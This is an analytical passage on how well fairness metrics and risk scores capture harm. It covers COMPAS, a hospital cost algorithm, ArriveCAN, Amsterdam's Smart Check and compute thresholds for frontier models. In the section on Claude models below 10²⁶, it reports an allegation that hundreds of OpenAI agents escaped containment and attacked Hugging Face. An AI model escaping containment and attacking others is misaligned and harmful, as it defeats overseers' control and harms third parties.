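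The harm from a false positive also depends on what a high score leads to. Chouldechova multiplies the extra sentence that a high score brings by the difference in false positive rates to get the average difference in punishment between groups among people who do not reoffend. If a high score adds ten months, then with ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who do not reoffend would serve about 2.1 months more on average than white defendants who do not. If a high score led to drug treatment or help finding a job instead, a false positive would do much less harm.

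However, ProPublica's metric has the same weakness as the impact ratio, in that it depends on who is in the group. If police in the earlier example arrested 50 more people from Group A who were obviously low-risk and did not reoffend, Group A's false positive rate would fall from 20% to 10%. The software would look fairer, even though it would treat the original defendants as before.

Among Broward County defendants who were not arrested again, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Differences in age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge explain only part of this gap. When Chouldechova adjusted for them, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

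ProPublica's two-year dataset also included too many reoffenders because of an error over a cut-off date, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). Correcting the error lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates barely change, because the first is calculated only from non-reoffenders and the second only from reoffenders. The overall PPV is calculated from both groups, and would fall from 61% to about 52% if the extra reoffenders had typical scores. The error therefore had little effect on ProPublica's main finding, but it made a high COMPAS score look more accurate than it was.

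### Arrests as a record of crime

Both sides counted a new arrest as reoffending, but many crimes never lead to an arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some of the defendants ProPublica counted as false positives probably did commit another crime.

These gaps would distort comparisons less if police caught offenders from every group at the same rate. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), by Fogliato and colleagues, cites ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offences. Fogliato and colleagues found that the likelihood of arrest for violent crime also varies with the offender's race, though some researchers have considered these arrests a much less biased measure.

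A tool can pass a fairness test based on such records and still treat people unfairly. Suppose that 40 of 100 people reoffend in each of two groups, but police patrol Group C's neighbourhoods more heavily and catch more of its offenders:

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 40 | 40 |
| Arrested again | 30 | 15 |
| High-risk label | 30 | 15 |
| High-risk label and arrested again | 24 | 12 |
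| PPV according to arrest records | 80% | 80% |
| FNR according to arrest records | 20% | 20% |

Both groups reoffend equally often, but an auditor with only the arrest records would find equal PPVs and equal false negative rates, and would probably conclude that Group C gets more high-risk labels because its members reoffend more. If a high-risk label leads to detention, members of Group C go to jail twice as often for the same behaviour.

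The base rates of 51% and 39% in the COMPAS data are also arrest rates, so the same doubt applies to them. Differences in policing could account for some of the gap that makes the two sides' metrics incompatible, but ProPublica's data cannot show how much.

Bias in arrest records also affects comparisons between similar people. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) compares risk scores for people of different races who have the same age, gender and criminal history, and examines the bias that results from using arrests to measure that history. If two people each have three past arrests, the one from a heavily policed neighbourhood may have committed fewer crimes, so matching them on arrests can make their histories look more alike than they are.

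Adding a variable can make a tool worse. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used 25,918 felony cases from a US county to train two models to predict arrests. One used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody can observe all reoffending, so the researchers simulated it under a range of assumptions. If people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same record, the model without the location predicted crime better. If they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend, adding the location helped. Arrest data alone cannot establish which assumption is correct, so a developer who only checks how well a model predicts arrests could add the location and make the predictions of crime worse.

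### Health costs as a record of need

Health care offers a better test of a proxy because researchers can compare it with medical records. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues made this comparison in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) for the software that predicted patients' costs to find those who needed extra care. They obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the extra-care programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

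The software predicted costs well, which was its stated job. Black and white patients with the same score had roughly the same costs the following year. At the median score, average costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. An auditor who checked whether the scores were calibrated for cost would have found little wrong.

The results for health were very different. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. This was because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and the more accurately the software predicted costs, the more closely it reproduced this difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination may all reduce the care that Black patients receive.

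To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained new models on different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The change reduced some of the accuracy about costs, since the highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs under the cost model and 12.1% under the chronic conditions model. Doctors corrected little of the problem, since 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

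The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because doctors can only record conditions they have diagnosed. Poor access to care may hide some illness among Black patients, in which case the real gap would be larger. The researchers found the same pattern in measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar. The data come from one hospital, but the software was used across the country, and many competing products also predicted costs.

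Where a better outcome exists, a developer may not need much data to find it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that could identify the least biased of three outcomes (total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions) using 1,024 patients, about 3% of a health-claims dataset. Someone still has to suggest a better outcome and collect data on it, and for crime there may be no such data to collect.

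Faulty inputs can also harm patients, even if the outcome measure is valid. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines a model that used patients' family history of disease, which the records captured less completely for Black patients. Without information about race, the model underestimated their risk. A version that included race was better calibrated, and Black patients made up 74.4% of the half it ranked as higher risk, up from 66.1%.

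### Missing or inferred group membership

An auditor cannot calculate any of these metrics without knowing which group each person belongs to. Jacobs and Wallach recommend that people report their own group, but agencies and companies often lack such data. ProPublica relied on the race the sheriff's office recorded for each defendant. Obermeyer and colleagues used patients' own reports, but counted patients as white if the records gave no other race.

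Jacobs and Wallach warn that inferring race or gender from other information, such as names and addresses, is likely to cause harm even when it is done carefully, partly because the categories themselves are disputed and vary between cultures. Errors in these inferences also change the measured false positive rates. If an auditor of the court software put a random 20% of each group in the wrong group, the rates would appear, on average, to be 17.0% and 10.3% instead of 20% and 8.6%, and the apparent gap would shrink from 11.4 percentage points to 6.7.

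Random mistakes like these mix the groups together and make a disparity look smaller, but other mistakes could make it look larger. For example, if the method identified members of a minority mainly by their neighbourhood, it would miss those who lived elsewhere, and the auditor would in effect be comparing neighbourhoods. Leaving out everyone whose group is unknown can also distort the comparison if those people had unusually good or bad results. A fairness report should therefore explain how the auditor determined group membership, how many people lacked group data, and how much the result changes under other plausible assumptions about them.

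### Justifying the choice of metric

Publishing every available metric would not settle which one matters most when they conflict. In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) propose justifying the choice in two steps. First, the assessor takes a concept, such as fairness, and chooses a conception of it, which is a more specific interpretation that suits the situation. The assessor judges the conception by how well it serves the purpose of having the concept, which for fairness might be to promote social harmony and trust. Second, the assessor works out what matters under that conception, finds something measurable that captures it, and defends any weights used to combine several measures.

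Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's main example is a bank that uses AI to approve loans. They apply the philosopher John Rawls's principle that social and economic inequalities should be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. They argue that the choice of metric should therefore depend on which outcome most affects that group's finances. They cite simulations in which the most costly outcome is a loan that the borrower cannot repay. In lending, this is a false positive, because the bank approved someone who then defaulted. They therefore favour equal false positive rates over equal approval rates.

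A hypothetical bank with 100 applicants from each of two groups shows the difference:

| | Better-off group | Worse-off group, equal approval rates | Worse-off group, equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay a loan | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Approved | 70 | 70 | 54 |
| Approved and repaid | 68 | 55 | 50 |
| Approved and defaulted | 2 | 15 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 2/20 = 10% | 15/40 = 37.5% | 4/40 = 10% |

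Compared with equal false positive rates, equal approval rates give the worse-off group five more successful loans and 11 more defaults. If a default does at least half as much harm as a successful loan does good, the group is better off with equal false positive rates. If defaults were nearly harmless, for example because the law protected borrowers well, the same conception of fairness would favour equal approval rates. The choice of metric therefore depends on how loans and defaults affect borrowers, as well as on the conception of fairness.

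In other settings, the same method leads to different metrics. For some medical diagnoses, false negatives matter more because a missed illness does the most damage. In hiring, Rawls' demand for equal opportunity takes priority, so the question is whether an applicant's background causes a different result. For car insurance, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe a proposal by Baumann and Loi that people with similar risks should share the costs equally. This supports a version of predictive parity in which customers who pay the same premium have the same expected claims, whatever their group.

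Someone who rejects Rawls can follow the same procedure and arrive at a different metric, so the procedure does not produce a single right answer. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that choosing between conceptions will remain difficult. Like Jacobs and Wallach, they want assessors at least to state which one they adopted.

Equal false positive rates are also only a proxy for how well off the worst-off people are, which is what Rawls cared about. A bank could equalise the rates by making more bad loans to the better-off group, or by refusing everyone, and neither would help the worse-off group. The bank also never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it has to estimate part of the false positive rate. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recommend combining equal rates with accuracy, and checking the worse-off group's financial position directly where possible.

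### Whether a statistic can capture justice

LaCroix and Luccioni, cited by Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, argue that nobody can build a benchmark for how ethical an AI system is. Jacobs and Wallach make a narrower criticism of metrics that compare groups within a single system. They argue that many understandings of fairness depend on some idea of justice, and that a metric that leaves this out is unlikely to help remedy historical wrongs. The loan table, for instance, records that 80 people in one group and 60 in the other could repay, but not why the groups differ, whether rejected applicants received an explanation, or whether a public programme could have helped them.

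Buijsman and Veluwenkamp accept much of this. They point out that hiring by lottery would satisfy demographic parity and still seem unfair. They propose dividing fairness into parts, such as fair outcomes and fair procedures, and using several metrics for each if necessary. This covers more of the concept, but some parts may have no good metric, and someone still has to weigh the parts against each other.

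The criticism is a convincing reason not to certify a system as fair because of its score, but a much weaker reason to stop measuring. Obermeyer and colleagues showed, without a complete theory of justice, that Black patients were sicker than white patients with equally high scores, and their figures identified what to change. Others can check a report that a bank has "equal false positive rates among people who would default", but calling the bank's system "fair" claims far more than the number can support.

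### Whether fairness metrics measure risk

Even a well-chosen fairness metric may not measure risk. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) use a definition from risk science, in which risk combines the severity of an activity's consequences with their uncertainty. They checked whether each of 21 metrics that researchers had used to evaluate hiring tools was mathematically a probability. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1.

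Twenty of the 21 metrics failed, including the impact ratio and differences in error rates. Wilson and colleagues classify these as measures of severity. The exception measures how well a classifier can guess someone's gender or another sensitive characteristic from the rest of an application. Wilson and colleagues also examined 28 sets of published results, and 21 gave only a single figure, with no confidence interval or other indication of how much it might vary.

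The classification overstates what the metrics measure. An impact ratio of 0.70 shows how unequal two selection rates are. It is not a probability, but it is not a measure of severity either, because it doesn't show how many people lost a job or what that meant for them. The one metric that passed gives the chance of recovering a sensitive characteristic, not the chance that anyone suffers discrimination. None of the 21 metrics on its own measures the risk of unfair hiring by the definition Wilson and colleagues use.

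An evaluator can make an average fairness metric more informative by also reporting the range of results behind it. Wilson and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which language models ranked real CVs with added names that suggested the applicant's race and gender. For one model, the average impact ratio between white and Black men was 0.763, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.759 to 0.768. But the ratios for individual screening exercises ranged from 0.042 to 1, and about 55% of them were below the usual 0.8 cut-off. An employer would learn much more from this spread than from the average, because the model's results were close to equal for some jobs and extremely unequal for others.

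Wilson and colleagues then tried a cut-off of 0.666, the point at which a difference becomes statistically significant when an employer selects 50 people from two groups of equal size. Only about 21% of the exercises fell below it. The researchers combined the two results to put the chance of harm between 19.67% and 56.70%. This range could mislead readers, because most of its width comes from using two definitions of harm, not from uncertainty about how the model behaves. More CVs would narrow the confidence interval around each figure, but would not show which cut-off an employer or regulator should use.

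## Whether scores predict later harm

If an impact score measures risk, high-scoring systems should cause more harm than low-scoring systems with the same safeguards. Nobody appears to have published a test of this for any official AI instrument. The available evidence is a few well-documented cases in which problems followed an assessment, and some studies that compare companies' own statements about risk with databases of AI incidents.

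### What a test would need

To test whether scores predict harm, an evaluator would need scores that assessors finalized before anyone knew how the systems turned out, because a system's risks are easier to see once it has failed. The evaluator would also need enough systems at each score level, and a record of harm that covers low-scoring systems as thoroughly as high-scoring ones.

Canada may not yet have enough systems to test whether scores predict harm. The 22 published assessments that Kaye counted in 2024 would give only five or six systems per level even if they were spread evenly. Suppose a Level III system has a 30% chance of causing serious harm in a given year and a Level I system has a 10% chance. With five systems at each level, there is a 34% chance that the number causing serious harm would be no higher at Level III than at Level I, so the test would miss a real difference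 in risk. With 60 systems at each level, this would happen less than 1% of the time. Serious harm is probably much rarer than this, so a real test would need even more systems.

Safeguards can hide the relationship between scores and harm, and a larger sample doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that without any safeguards, 5 of 100 Level I systems and 20 of 100 Level III systems would harm someone. If the stricter rules for Level III prevent three-quarters of that group's harm, five systems in each group will cause harm. An evaluator would find no relationship between level and harm, although the levels ranked the systems correctly and the safeguards worked. The evaluator would get the same result if the levels were meaningless and the safeguards did nothing. To tell these two cases apart, the evaluator has to compare systems that had different scores but the same safeguards, or estimate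 what would have happened without the safeguards.

### ArriveCAN

Canada launched ArriveCAN on 30 April 2020 to collect travel and health information from people entering the country. According to the House of Commons, most travellers had to use it between November 2020 and September 2022. The Public Health Agency of Canada released an impact assessment on 27 October 2021, according to the Open Government Portal. The Government of Canada describes the assessment as covering one function of the app, the automated scanning of travellers' proof of vaccination.

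The assessment put the system at Level II, partly on the grounds that a border officer would inspect the proof by hand if the scanner failed to recognise it, so any effect would be "both reversible and brief in duration". *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2023) quotes this answer and describes what happened eight months later.

On 28 June 2022 the government released version 3.0 of the app. Some people with Apple devices selected the travellers for a trip, saved the form and finished it later. In these cases the app did not determine whether the traveller was exempt from quarantine and kept the default value, "false". As a result, about 10,200 people who had met the conditions for exemption received instructions to quarantine and a warning of fines of up to $5,000. Some could also expect a call from a public health official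 who had the same wrong information.

Border officers didn't catch the error because they worked in a separate application, which made its own assessment and correctly showed these travellers as exempt. The wrong value would change only if an officer edited the traveller's file, and the officers had no reason to do so.

| | What the assessment described | What happened in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The scanner cannot recognise a proof of vaccination | The app records a vaccinated traveller as not exempt |
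| What the officer sees | A document to inspect by hand | A traveller who is correctly shown as exempt |
| Who makes the final decision | The officer | The app, which sends the instruction after the traveller has left the border |
| Time to correct | Brief | 16 days to find the fault, 22 to fix it, 28 to email the people affected |

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that the Canada Border Services Agency had broken the Privacy Act by not taking all reasonable steps to keep its information accurate. The office found failings in testing, human intervention and correction. The agency disagreed. It had run more than 1,800 test cases on the new version, and it pointed out that the fault affected only 0.5% of submissions, too few for routine monitoring to detect. The office accepted the point about monitoring but thought complaints from vaccinated travellers should have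 alerted the agency within days. Since at least April, the agency's contact page had included a form for people who received quarantine notices by mistake, so it already knew such errors were possible.

The case is ambiguous as a test of the score. The assessment relied on a human check that failed when people needed it, which is a real flaw in the reasoning behind the rating. But the agency had assessed the scanner, and the error was in the exemption status, in a version of the app that did not exist at the time of the assessment. Level II also means moderate impact, and a mistaken order to stay at home, which a traveller could question by phone, may be just the sort of harm that level is meant to cover.

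The timing of assessments also matters. In committee testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness said that the only available assessment they knew of came a year and a half after the app's launch, and that the government did not repeat it when it made major updates. A new assessment in June 2022 might have led someone to ask which system sent the notices and whether an officer's decision controlled them, or it might have repeated the old answer.

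One case cannot show whether Level II systems cause more harm than Level I systems, or how many other Level II systems have worked without trouble. The ArriveCAN failure was also unusually visible, because the travellers knew they were vaccinated and complained, which is how the agency found the fault. An underpaid employment insurance claimant may not know that the payment is wrong.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

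Amsterdam provides more direct evidence on prediction because the city measured a system's fairness during development and again in live use. Caseworkers there screen welfare applications and pass doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit applicants at home. The city built a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a higher share of those investigations.

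The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and none of them was gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative news organisation, obtained the model and had the city run tests on the applicants' data, which privacy law prevented the city from sharing. For the original model, the results by nationality were:

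| Metric | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose to equalise the second row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, because officials reasoned that an unnecessary investigation is a burden and every group should carry the same amount of it. The choice is defensible, but it makes this disparity look smaller. The false positive share for non-Dutch applicants was 1.3 times that for Dutch applicants, while their false positive rate, in the last row, was 1.7 times as high. The ratios differ because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants in these data had nothing to investigate (about 40%, against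 53% of Dutch applicants). If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.7%, the non-Dutch false positive rate would still have been 34%, compared with 25.9% for Dutch applicants.

The original model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. To reduce this bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among the rest. After the change, the two groups had almost the same false positive share.

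Other gaps widened, including the one between full-time parents and everyone else. The share of flags that were wrong also became more unequal between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The conflict Chouldechova described rules out equality on every metric at once, but a developer can sometimes improve a poor model on several of them together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the case when it describes this kind of trade-off as mathematically guaranteed.

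By the spring of 2023, Amsterdam was confident in its model. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate. The city had also completed assessments of data protection and human rights, among others. Internal tests had shown a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republished an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*.

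The pilot that followed covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. In the earlier tests, the model had been biased against men and people without Dutch nationality, but in the pilot it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

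More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened, so a cut-off that suited the training data was probably too low for real applicants. That would explain the extra investigations but not the reversal. The city also admitted that deciding whether an application deserved investigation was partly subjective. If investigators in the pilot judged some groups' applications more strictly than before, the measured bias would change even if the model's behaviour did not.

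Chance could also account for part of the reversal. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.25% of the women, a relative gap of about 22%. The *z* statistic would be about 1.4, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. If both rates were twice as high, *z* would be about 2.2, slightly above the threshold. A pilot of this size can detect a large bias but leaves a lot of doubt about a relative gap of 22%.

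In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed the algorithm was heavily biased. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted to test for about another year but conceded that the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals.

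The fairness result from development therefore predicted the pilot result poorly, even though the city had chosen its metric carefully, consulted outside experts and compared the model with its own staff. The case is strong evidence against treating a test on past data as a forecast, but it shows much less about how often such forecasts fail, because few governments have published comparable results from before and after a launch.

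### Checking scores against incident databases

Public databases now hold thousands of reports of harm involving AI, which seem to offer a way to test scores without waiting for a new study. The closest published attempt is *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which compares 9,001 incidents from three databases with the risk disclosures that 328 companies had made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It sorts both into 24 types of risk and checks whether each company had warned investors about the type of risk involved before the incident happened.

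For 1,901 incidents, the companies had made filings both before and after. In half of these cases, the company mentioned that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. One of these harms to society was a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The share of incidents with no mention falls from 50% to 42% when the risks are grouped into seven broad categories instead of 24.

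Companies write these filings for investors, so they may be legally correct to leave out a harm to the public. A government questionnaire has a different purpose and might cover such harms better. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) makes a similar comparison with model cards, the documents developers publish about their models. Allmendinger and colleagues summarise its main finding as a lack of attention to fraud and manipulation.

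Researchers could use the same method to find harms that a questionnaire omits, which would be useful evidence about content validity but would not establish whether scores predict harm. Allmendinger and colleagues included only companies with at least one recorded incident, and a company that listed all 24 risks in every filing would have got a perfect result. To test a score, an evaluator also needs to know how many high-scoring systems caused no harm, and an incident database doesn't record those systems.

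Some datasets attach a risk level to each incident, as *RiskNet* (2026) does for incidents it draws from news reports. These levels can help researchers sort incidents, but they are assigned after the harm, so they cannot show what an assessor would have predicted.

The records also have large gaps. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database, one of the three that Allmendinger and colleagues used, relies almost entirely on English-language media, which favour surprising or controversial events. The paper adds that the database includes only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media. Slow harms are especially easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives the examples of growing dependence on a chatbot and subtle persuasion, which rarely produce a single event to report. Companies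 reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in the filings study.

Uneven reporting can make a score appear to predict harm when it doesn't. Suppose 20 of 100 Level I systems and 20 of 100 Level III systems cause harm, but the Level III systems carry public notices and attract more journalists. If a database records half of the harmful Level III systems and a tenth of the harmful Level I systems, it will contain ten from Level III and two from Level I. Level III systems will then appear five times as likely to cause harm, although the true rates are equal.

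Compulsory reporting would help with some of this. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, though not to the public, so a regulator could eventually have better records than any outside researcher. But this requirement won't produce reports about systems wrongly placed in a lower category, and those misclassifications are the most important errors to find when testing the classification.

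## Training compute and other general measures of frontier models

A law on frontier models has to classify them before they have any record of harm, and preferably before their training ends. Legislators in the EU, California and New York all use training compute as a proxy for the harm a model could do. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

### The thresholds and the other criteria

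The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the "high impact capabilities" that put a model in the systemic-risk category. The threshold is unchanged in the consolidated text of July 2026, which appears in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*.

A model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations can still fall into the category if an evaluation with benchmarks or other indicators shows that it has high impact capabilities, or if the European Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria for designation, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, include the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the size or quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output. The Commission must also update the thresholds when better algorithms or hardware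 make this necessary. Its guidelines use a lower figure, 10²³ operations, as one criterion for whether a model is general-purpose at all, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Revenue doesn't indicate how dangerous a model is, but the revenue threshold spares small companies the most expensive duties.

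New York's RAISE Act originally applied to models that exceeded both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version covers the same models as California's law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that it adopts California's revenue test. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

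| | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Effect of crossing it | The law presumes systemic risk | The model is a frontier model |
| Way to include a model below it | Capability evaluation or Commission decision | None in the definition |
| Further test of the developer | None in Article 51 | Revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties |

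### Estimating compute from a training plan

For most language models, a developer can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

*C ≈ 6 × N × D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

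A model with 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data would take about

*6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations*

The EU would presume that this model posed systemic risk, while California and New York would not count it as a frontier model. The developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens to cross those states' threshold.

The formula covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. California's total also includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward good outputs. If the developer in the example used another 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.03 × 10²⁶ and the model would be covered. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and *N* is then the number in use. A model with two trillion parameters could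 therefore take no more compute to train than the one in the example.

### How better algorithms wear down a threshold

With the same methods and similar data, more compute generally produces a more capable model, but developers keep finding methods that need less of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which means a developer could reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the compute.

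| Years later | Compute for what once took 10²⁶ | Compute for what once took 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

At this rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take less than 10²⁵ after about 15 months. In the last column, the EU would have presumed that a model posed systemic risk when it adopted the Act in 2024, but within three years an equally capable model would need less than 10²³ operations, too few to meet the compute criterion for a general-purpose model.

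These extrapolations are rough, especially for small training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help little at small scales and more at large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a new model design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A gain found at the frontier may therefore be smaller for a developer with a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. The conclusion depends less on the exact rate. If efficiency only tripled each year, a tenfold fall in the compute needed would take about two years instead of 15 months.

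Whether a threshold should fall at the same pace depends on what legislators want it to identify. California's Department of Technology has to review the definition every year so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The right threshold for this relative standard depends on how much compute the leading developers use. But the law is meant to address catastrophic harm, and legislators acknowledge in its opening findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose that danger too. A model that could help someone build a weapon doesn't become less dangerous when a better one appears. To keep covering such models, the threshold would have to fall as training became more efficient, which would bring in more and more small developers.

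### The Claude models below 10²⁶

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, so California's broader way of counting does not bring these models above the threshold.

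Claude models trained with no more than 10²⁶ operations are not frontier models under SB 53, however capable they are. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer because of its other models. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on LessWrong, thinks Anthropic's wording allows for the possibility that its largest models used more than 10²⁶ operations. But transparency reports and incident reports are compulsory only for frontier models. If a smaller Claude model caused a critical safety incident, the law would encourage Anthropic to report it but not require it to. The same gap will exist in New York from January.

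Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, outside regulation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that California's attorney general alleges hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped containment in July and attacked Hugging Face for more than two days. If McCandlish meant the same incident, the threshold excluded the kind of case the law was written for.

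The consequences in the EU are less clear, because a model below 10²⁶ may be above or below 10²⁵. At least some Claude models are probably between the two. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, and McCandlish expects that change to bring more Claude models under regulation. The EU would already presume that those models pose systemic risk. Models below 10²⁵ have no automatic trigger, so the Commission would first have to notice such a model and would then need an evaluation or a designation.

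Anthropic's proposal would close much of the present gap in the US, but at a sixfold rate of improvement it would make up for only about 15 months of progress. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute thresholds as a first filter. A regulator would use compute to choose which models to examine, and other evidence to decide what safeguards those models need. Compute suits this purpose because it is easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before training, and a count of operations is harder to dispute than a judgement about capability. The same qualities matter under California's law, which requires the Department of Technology to consider each year whether developers can tell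 before training if the law will apply, how complicated that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to work. Developers can improve a model without much more training by using better data or letting it spend more time on each answer. Compute can also overstate capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4's developer pretrained it on more data than any earlier model had used, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. In test theory terms, compute leaves out part of capability and includes an irrelevant factor, inefficient training.

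The Claude figures support Hooker's main point, since a filter that misses frontier models is failing at its one task. They also weaken the claim that compute is hard to dispute. Outsiders had overestimated how much compute Anthropic used, and Nesov had put one line of Claude models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. An early hint came in 2025, when Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model, though it expected future models to be much bigger (Willison, 2025). A regulator with access to a developer's records can check the count, but one without it has to trust the developer or rely on estimates that may be several times too high.

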